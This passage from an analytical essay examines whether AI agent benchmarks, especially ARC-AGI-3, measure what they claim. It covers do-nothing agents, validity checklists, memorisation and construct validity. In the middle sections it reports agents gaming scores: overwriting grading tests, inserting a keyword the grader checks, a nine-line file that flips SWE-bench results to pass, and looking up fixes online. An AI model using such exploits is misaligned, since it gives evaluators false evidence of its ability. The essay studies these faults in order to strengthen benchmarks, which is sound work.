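where W is 1 for a won level and 0 for a lost one. Some maps are too large to finish, but they still give bounds. Counting every unexplored state as a loss gives the lowest possible chance, and counting every one as a win gives the highest.

The chance of winning the tutorial level of the game ls20 by luck is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit. ARC Prize accepts this because tutorials are meant to be easy. The first level also carries little weight. In a six-level game, a 1 in 355 chance of winning it adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the expected score. The same chance on a late level would add more, which is a good reason to be strict there.

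However, a level that random play almost never solves can still be easy to search. Suppose a lock opens after eight correct clicks in order on a panel of ten buttons, and a wrong click resets it. A random sequence of eight clicks has a 1 in 100 million chance of opening it. If the lock shows how many clicks were right, a program that records the correct ones can find the sequence one button at a time, in at most 360 clicks.

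Search programs of this sort did well in the 2025 trial competition, and ARC Prize then promised games that would better resist brute force. It also promised caps and early exits, because some recordings of agents repeating moves had grown to tens of gigabytes. Running the trial's best search agents on every new game, under the official action budget, would be a stricter check than random play.

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) argues that the public games fail even the simple check. It reports that trivial strategies can win all 25, ten of them with a single blind move, and that a click without coordinates wins 18 through a bug in the game library. I doubt this, because every game has at least six levels, so ordinary play cannot win one in a single move. Liew's overall score of 21.16% for four wins in 25 games also works out to 132.25% per win, but the official rule caps each game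 at 100%. Liew may have counted a cleared level, or a false signal from the software, as a won game. Sending the same moves to ARC Prize's server and reading the official scorecard would show whether they win the games.

### Agents that do nothing

In some benchmarks, an agent can score well without taking any action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation that checks the final state of a database. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so it scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

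The GPT-4o agent's 35% is therefore hard to interpret. In every 100 tasks, it could have completed 35 of the 62 that require some action and wrongly granted all 38 impossible requests. It could also have passed 35 of the impossible tasks and none of the others. Scoring the two groups separately would show which happened. Repeating the test would not expose the do-nothing agent, because it passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k tries, stays at 38% for any k.

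Zhu and colleagues found another trivial strategy for tasks that ask for information. The scorer looked for the right text anywhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. This worked on a further 2% of the airline tasks.

The retail half of τ-bench has the same fault on a smaller scale. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran an empty record through the official scorer, which passed it on 5 of 115 retail tasks because those tasks require neither a database change nor a reply. When the paper corrupted one database entry in a successful run, the score fell from 1 to 0. The scorer detected a wrong action in that test, but on some tasks it gives an empty record the same passing score as a correct refusal.

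Designers can prevent agents from earning points without the capability by requiring some evidence that the agent did the work, such as a reply that gives the right reason for refusing. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office tasks, an agent that gives one uninformative reply and uses no tools passes none of the 397 tasks.

### The checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings, and earlier reports of similar faults, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. When both hold, a pass is evidence of the capability. τ-bench's impossible tasks do not meet both conditions, since an agent can pass them without knowing any airline rules.

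The checklist has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Designers should, for example, clear data from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and write a program that completes each task to show that the task is possible. They should also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, something may be broken, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.

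Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. Some errors made agents look worse than they were. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, so one agent's score on that section was 28 points too low.

Readers should look at which items a benchmark fails, because the number it satisfies is a poor summary of how far to trust it. *MultiVerse* satisfies 28 of the 33 items that apply to it, by its developers' own count. One of the gaps is a human baseline, which they left out because of the cost. That gap limits comparisons with people but doesn't let a model earn points without the capability. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the agent could overwrite the tests that graded its work, even though they were in a password-protected archive.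 That failure alone allowed a score of 100% without solving any task.

### Exploiting the score

An agent that gets points by overwriting the tests is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

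That agent would have had a superhuman human-normalised score but a completion score of zero. Reporting both is an easy way to catch this sort of exploit. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can't earn points by circling because only finished levels earn credit, and the cap on level scores limits the gain from a shortcut within a level.

A 2025 case involves CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause with a SLEEP command. The scorer looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a request, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%. In another task, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting the server directly. The designers noticed because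 agents kept passing in trial runs. After they blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

Searching for such faults by hand is slow, so *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates it. Its program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and write an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to an agent under test. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

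One of the nine was SWE-bench Verified, which gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and tests whether its changes fix the bug. The tests run in the same container as the agent's changes. BenchJack's exploit adds a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically, and the file changes every result to a pass.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked them again. After three rounds, BenchJack could find no more exploits in OSWorld or the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the repairs stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack soon found others. An agent that can alter the place where grading happens can keep looking for new exploits, so the designers would have to move the grading somewhere the agent can't alter. The results for OSWorld and WebArena don't prove that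 those benchmarks are secure, because another attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

BenchJack shows what an agent could do, but finding out what tested agents actually did requires reading the records of their runs. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every run, and people check each suspected exploit against the commands that the agent issued. An attempted exploit counts even if it failed or the agent later reversed it. The reviewers don't require the agent to have stated its intention, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. They also published 11 borderline cases that they did not count, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

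SWE-bench Pro takes its bugs from public projects, so the real fix may be online or in the project's saved history. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, repeated the test, deleting the history before each run and blocking the network except for downloads of standard software packages. According to gmagazine, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, and these restrictions lowered its score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

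Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points. If the model had been unable to solve those tasks without looking up the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32% with the network blocked. It fell by only 14 points, so the model could evidently have solved most of them by itself. When the record shows an exploit, the success is poor evidence of skill, but the model may still have the skill. Blocking the network may also have removed some legitimate help, such as online documentation, in which case the true effect of the shortcut was smaller than 14 points.

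### Memorised games and lookalikes

A model can earn points without the capability if it is already familiar with the test, even when the scorer has no faults. The simplest case is familiarity with the exact tasks. To show how much this can raise a score, ARC Prize released a program that only replays recorded human moves, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scores 100% on the public games. (ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists what is probably the same program at 95.3%, so the 100% may refer to finished levels.) Any developer could also include ARC Prize's 342 published recordings of human play in training data.

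A model can benefit from another player's experience without copying its moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes agents that share what they have learned, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 96.42% on the public games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The result is useful for anyone who wants a cheap model to take over work from an expensive one, but the manuals supplied the rules of the games, and finding out those rules is most of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

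Testers can prevent information from one run from carrying over to another. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), every game starts with a new agent and an empty workspace, with no files or conversation from other games. This precaution can't remove anything the model learned about the games in training.

Training on lookalike tasks is harder to detect. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of tasks in the style of the benchmark, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that this can scale to millions of tasks, enough to cover most of what a test might contain. The model may then have little left to learn during the test, even if it has never seen any of the test tasks.

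Mirroring the board would defeat a program that replays recorded moves, because the moves would go the wrong way. It would barely affect the score of a model trained on thousands of similar games. Only a game with unfamiliar mechanics would lower that model's score substantially.

ARC Prize believes that such training, whether deliberate or not, inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, without being told it. A model that knew the ten colours but not their numbers would guess both of these correctly only once in 90 tries, so this is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material. That material could have been lookalike training or ordinary web pages about ARC, which has been public since 2019, and the evidence doesn't show how much this familiarity raised the model's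 scores. Testers could estimate the effect by changing which number stands for each colour and measuring how much, if at all, the score falls.

The size of a collection of lookalike tasks is a poor guide to how much it helps. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes 91,193 generated training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, which has 1,000 official ones. The output grid has the same shape as the input in about 10% of examples in the generated tasks, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. A developer could train on all the generated tasks and still leave much of the real test uncovered.

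The same work took models that others had tuned for ARC and tested them on 30 generated tasks held out of training. The models solved 10–17% of these tasks, but 30–33% of the public evaluation inputs in single attempts. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain the gap, but a typical generated task is also nearly twice as long, so the models may have found the generated tasks harder.

### Held-back games

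The usual defence against familiarity with the tasks is to keep some of them secret and compare an agent's scores on the public and secret sets. This comparison is easiest to interpret when the sets are equally difficult, as ARC Prize intended for ARC-AGI-2. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.11% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. With 120 public tasks, the standard error of the public score alone is about 4 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The paper suggests other causes, including an unreliable connection to OpenAI's models and a privacy setting that disabled tools. These results give little reason to think that the solver had memorised the public tasks.

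But comparing scores on matched public and private tasks can't reveal whether a system was trained on imitations of the public ones. If both sets contain the same kind of task, practice on thousands of imitations helps equally with both, and the scores stay close together. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 share few mechanics with the public ones, so training on imitations of the public games should help much less with the private ones.

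However, the private games are also harder, so a lower score on them may have nothing to do with familiarity. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. It may have had prior information about the public games, or the semi-private games may have been too difficult for it.

Human results would help show whether a model scores lower on the semi-private games because they are harder or because it is familiar with the public ones. Suppose people average 48% on the public games and 36% on the semi-private games, a drop of a quarter. If a model's score also drops by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, greater difficulty is enough to explain it. If the model's score drops to 10%, familiarity becomes a more likely explanation, although some games may be harder for models than for people. ARC Prize hasn't published the human average needed for this check.

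Another approach is to match difficulty using a reference model. *Continual-ARC* (2026) did this to choose new benchmark games resembling those of ARC-AGI-3. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidate games, and the developers kept a set of 25 on which another model, Kimi, solved 28% of the levels, the same share as on the public games.

The match is less reliable than it looks. The developers acknowledge that they chose the games using the same results that show the match, so some of the agreement may be luck that would disappear in a second test. No person has played the new games, and 15 of the 25 use only clicks, compared with 8 of the public games. Matching scores could also hide the familiarity with the public games that the new games are meant to expose. If Kimi had seen the public games in training, its score on them would be too high, and new games chosen to match that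 score would be too easy.

Secret games also become less secret with use. Each time ARC Prize tests a commercial model on the semi-private set, the game frames pass through the provider's computers. In competitions, entrants can learn from their scores without seeing the games. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest. If 1,000 equally good entries each had a 50% chance of winning each of 55 games, the top entry would score about 72% by luck alone. Organisers can avoid rewarding this luck by choosing the winner on games for which entrants have had no feedback.

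The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are easier to interpret than a gap between two sets. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on the semi-private games, a score it could not have earned by replaying solutions to the public ones. Training on a very wide range of generated games could still have contributed, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. ARC Prize could test for this with new games, written after the model's release and built on mechanics that appear in none of the earlier sets. If GPT-6.2 still played them as efficiently as people do, its skill would extend beyond the games it practised on, however it was trained.

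## Comparing scores with other evidence of the same capability

New games would show whether GPT-6.2's skill extends beyond the games it may have practised on, but they would still use the same grid, keys and scoring rule. Researchers have to compare a score with evidence from outside the benchmark to find out whether it reflects a broader ability, such as learning efficiently.

### Four kinds of outside evidence

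*Convergent* evidence is agreement between a test and other measures of the same ability. *Discriminant* evidence is weaker agreement with measures of different abilities. *Known-group* evidence comes from giving the test to groups expected to differ. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper on construct validity, church members and people who never went to church scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the church. *Predictive* evidence shows that scores predict later outcomes.

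In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined convergent and discriminant evidence in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which crosses several abilities with several ways of testing them. Suppose that 40 imaginary agents take four tests. Two of the tests measure how well an agent learns new rules, and two measure factual knowledge. For each ability, one test is a game and the other is a written exam. The table gives the correlations between scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

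| | Learning, game | Learning, written | Knowledge, game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, written | 0.70 | | |
| Knowledge, game | 0.45 | 0.20 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The learning game correlates at 0.70 with the written test of learning, which is good convergent evidence because the formats differ. Its correlations with the knowledge game (0.45) and the knowledge exam (0.25) are lower, as they should be. The higher correlation with the knowledge game than with the exam means that some of the learning game's score reflects skill at games in general. If the learning game correlated at 0.45 with the written test and 0.70 with the knowledge game, it would be a better measure of skill at games than of learning.

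In an interactive benchmark, the harness is part of the format. If two benchmarks both discard a model's reasoning after every move, models that take good notes will do well on both, so scores on the two benchmarks will correlate even if the games require quite different abilities.

### How often designers look for such evidence

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

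Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they accepted weak evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

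These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies and foundations publish themselves, such as ARC Prize's.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it is meant to. ARC-AGI-3 does well on several of these, including the definition and the analysis of errors. But the accompanying checklist also includes measuring the parts of an ability separately. ARC-AGI-3 combines its four abilities into one score, so a model that explores well but plans badly could get the same score as one that plans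 well but explores badly. ARC Prize also does not appear to have published correlations between ARC-AGI-3 scores and other tests of learning.

How much other evidence a benchmark score needs depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success would be reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence of human-expert mathematical reasoning, which also involves common sense and awareness of one's own thinking.

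The framework sets out five questions about any such claim: whether the test covers the relevant cases (content validity), whether it agrees with or predicts an accepted outcome (criterion validity), whether it measures the intended ability (construct validity), whether the results carry over to other settings (external validity), and what happens when people act on the score (consequential validity). A claim that an agent will win more games in the ARC-AGI-3 format depends mostly on content and criterion validity. A claim that it learns as efficiently as a person also needs convergent and discriminant evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test that fails to support the broad claim need not be discarded, because it may still support the narrow one.

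### One ability behind many benchmarks?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was meant to measure, dropped eight that had unreliable or nearly identical scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models.

Benchmarks for reasoning often agreed with benchmarks for knowledge as closely as they agreed with each other, so the labels don't identify separate abilities. A shared way of scoring answers, such as multiple choice or a language-model judge, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared ability label did. One popular measure of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A model might be asked, for example, which of two people is strong when the passage gives no clue,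 and it can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. All the benchmarks in the study used a single turn, so it's uncertain how far the findings apply to games.

Other studies find the same overlap by looking for a shared factor, a hidden quantity that would explain why models do well or badly on many tests at once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a similar pattern in 39 models and compared it to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

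The research organisation Epoch AI uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Schools use the method to compare pupils who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from published results, and calls C the Epoch Capabilities Index.

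The slope affects how precisely a score measures capability. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models well if their capability is near its difficulty, but hardly separates the others, because they all score close to 0% or 100%. ARC-AGI-3 probably has a steep slope too, since the best scores went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months.

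The scale is partly a convention. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step depends on the statistical model. A ten-point gain doesn't necessarily mean the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

Benchmark scores can correlate even when the benchmarks measure different abilities. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better. AI models similarly improve at nearly everything from one generation to the next, so their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but warned that comparing models from many years inflates these correlations.

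Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in these studies is often a stand-in for model size. His alternative statistical model treats size as a separate influence on capability and allows for measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws. The number of abilities found also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to narrow selections of benchmarks.

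### Where games fit

Some game scores follow the shared factor closely. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, that factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. BALROG, the set of six games that includes NetHack and Crafter, has a weight of 0.27 on it, close to the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a written test of graduate-level science. This is some evidence that BALROG measures general capability, but it also means that BALROG may add little information about a model beyond its score on a science exam.

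Other interactive benchmarks (TheAgentCompany, OSWorld and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio) have positive weights on a second component, while the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has a negative weight. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Epoch describes it as only borderline significant, but it fits with Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

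If a single ability drives all the scores, success in one game should carry over to other work. But developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Epoch notes that benchmark scores would look much the same either way, and treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities.

Nobody seems to have established which other benchmarks ARC-AGI-3 should be grouped with. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks in the index, among them BALROG, TheAgentCompany and the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, but not ARC-AGI-3. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four abilities instead of one. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks help define an ability labelled "fluid intelligence", which is separate from scientific knowledge and from skill at long agent tasks. ARC-AGI-3 could plausibly belong with those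 puzzles or with the agent tasks. The analysis had results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and needed extra assumptions to settle on these four abilities, so I wouldn't rely on the division too heavily.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models' results in six video games with their results on 20 other benchmarks, then tried to predict the models' ranking in each game from their scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.93 for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros and 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048.

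The 0.93 correlation is much less impressive than it looks, because the formula has six adjustable numbers (five weights and a constant) and was fitted to only eight models. If the weights could take any value, such a formula would explain about 71% of the variation in eight random results on average, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, so the fit probably excluded negative weights, which would lower this figure. A better test would be whether the formula predicts the rankings of models left out of the fit.

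*lmgame-Bench* also reports an experiment that avoids the problem of general progress by changing one model's skill and checking what else changes. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a simplified Sokoban. Its success on small Sokoban boards rose from 11.3% to 24.2%, and its score on WebShop, the online-shopping task, rose from 7.0% to 19.1%. It also improved at arranging blocks. It did not improve at school mathematics (89.5% before, 89.0% after), and it got worse at database questions. Sokoban evidently shares some skill with planning tasks that it doesn't share with mathematics. This is both convergent and discriminant evidence, but it comes from only one small model.

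*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared up to 22 model versions on four agent-safety benchmarks. Models that scored higher on written knowledge tests also tended to complete more tasks as agents, but they did not consistently behave more safely. A developer would therefore learn little about safety from completion scores alone.

### Why did GPT-5.6 Sol score 7.8%?

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI reported that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks open since the 1970s, and had beaten Pokémon FireRed. But the model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that members of the public could finish.

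A mathematician can start with a complete statement of the problem, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find out what the problem is, so someone could be very good at one and poor at the other. If ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure something that mathematics tests miss, a low correlation between the two would be useful discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that the tests measure different things.

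Pokémon FireRed is stronger evidence, because a player has to explore, remember and plan for many hours. But players have been writing guides to it since 2004, so Sol probably knew the rules and the goal before its first move. Slay the Spire 2 is better evidence still, because it came out after Sol's training cutoff and Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges. But the game is a sequel with instructions printed on its cards, so Sol probably had less to work out for itself, and one win doesn't show that Sol can win reliably.

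OpenAI says the harness hid an ability the model already had. The memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, which closed about 72% of the gap between Sol and OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

Better memory did not close the whole gap, however, and Sol still lost more than 60 points on the easier public games. Memory also can't be the only reason for the low official score. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored about four times as high as Sol on the official test, although the two models may not have had equivalent interfaces. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points to a real weakness in models of that period. It introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience, and reported that AI struggled to do so. The article appeared a day before Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, so this finding may not apply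 to Sol.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, but the harness seems to explain more of Sol's shortfall against the average person. Following Campbell and Fiske's approach, testers could check this by running Sol on Pokémon with the harness that discarded its reasoning, and on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness from its Pokémon run. If Sol got lost in Pokémon without its earlier reasoning, the contradiction would mostly disappear. If it still won, its trouble with ARC-AGI-3 would have more to do with unfamiliar games.

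### Did the first ARC-AGI detect reasoning models?

ARC Prize claims known-group and predictive evidence for the ARC-AGI series. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years even as they grew larger, and scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time to "precisely identify" this change. It adds that the benchmark was an early signal of something important, because reasoning models later made coding agents commercially useful.

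The difference between the two groups of models is real, and a test of reasoning ought to show it. The claim that only ARC-AGI-1 did so needs more support, because scores on other reasoning tests changed too. For example, OpenAI's launch results for o1 showed a large jump in competition mathematics. To show that ARC-AGI-1 was special, ARC Prize would have to compare it with other benchmarks over the same months and find that they missed the change or picked it up later. ARC Prize is also citing a single successful prediction, which it identified afterwards. A forecast published in advance, stating which models would do well at which jobs, would be far more convincing.

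A benchmark that detects a capability well at first can also become poor at it once models have trained on similar tasks, so evidence about a benchmark from 2024 doesn't establish what its successor measures in 2026.

ARC Prize was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result. It called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also pointed to its statement at the benchmark's launch that mastering the benchmark would not prove AGI.

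This is consistent if success at ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, since a system that can learn simple games may still lack much else that people have. On that view, low scores are more informative than high ones, because they show that a system lacks an ability people have. Sol's case weakens that evidence too, since the harness can cause a model to fail.

### Rescoring the same runs

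Outside evidence could also help settle whether ARC Prize should square its efficiency ratio. Any benchmark that stores its action counts could score the same runs in several ways and check which ranking best predicts performance outside the benchmark. Arguments about which agent deserves to rank higher tend not to settle the question.

Here are four imaginary agents that play many one-level games. "Efficiency" is the ratio of human actions to agent actions in the games they win. The last column is an outside result, the share of tasks each agent completes in office software it has never seen:

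| Agent | Games won | Efficiency | Completion score | Linear score | Squared score | New software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 0.4 | 90% | 36% | 14% | 55% |
| Q | 70% | 0.6 | 70% | 42% | 25% | 60% |
| R | 50% | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| S | 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The rank correlation with the software result is 0.8 for the completion score, 0.4 for the linear score and −0.6 for the squared score. The completion score therefore matches the software ranking best, while the squared score tends to reverse it. The squared score might do better if compared with a different outcome.

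A real version of this comparison would need many more than four agents, because a random ranking of four would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. Newer models do better at almost everything, so all three scores would seem to predict well if the agents came from different periods. The agents should therefore come from about the same period, or the analysis should adjust for general capability. The researchers should choose the outside tasks before they see the results. A separate test of learning, such as EBR-bench, would suit ARC-AGI-3 better than the Epoch index, since a scoring rule could track general capability closely and still measure learning poorly.

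Leading models may be the wrong ones to test, because few of them win slowly and the three rules would rank the rest in nearly the same order. The test therefore needs runs with a higher limit on actions and a wide range of agents, including some that rely on search.

No published study appears to have rescored the same runs under different rules and checked which scores best predict performance on outside tasks, for ARC-AGI-3 or any other interactive benchmark. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness for games, comes closest. It reports total actions beside RHAE to distinguish runs with the same score, and it uses success rates, partial progress or a human median on other benchmarks. But it doesn't test which of these measures predicts performance on other tasks. ARC Prize already has the action counts for its official runs, so rescoring them would cost almost nothing. Most of the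 expense would be in testing the same agents on the outside tasks.
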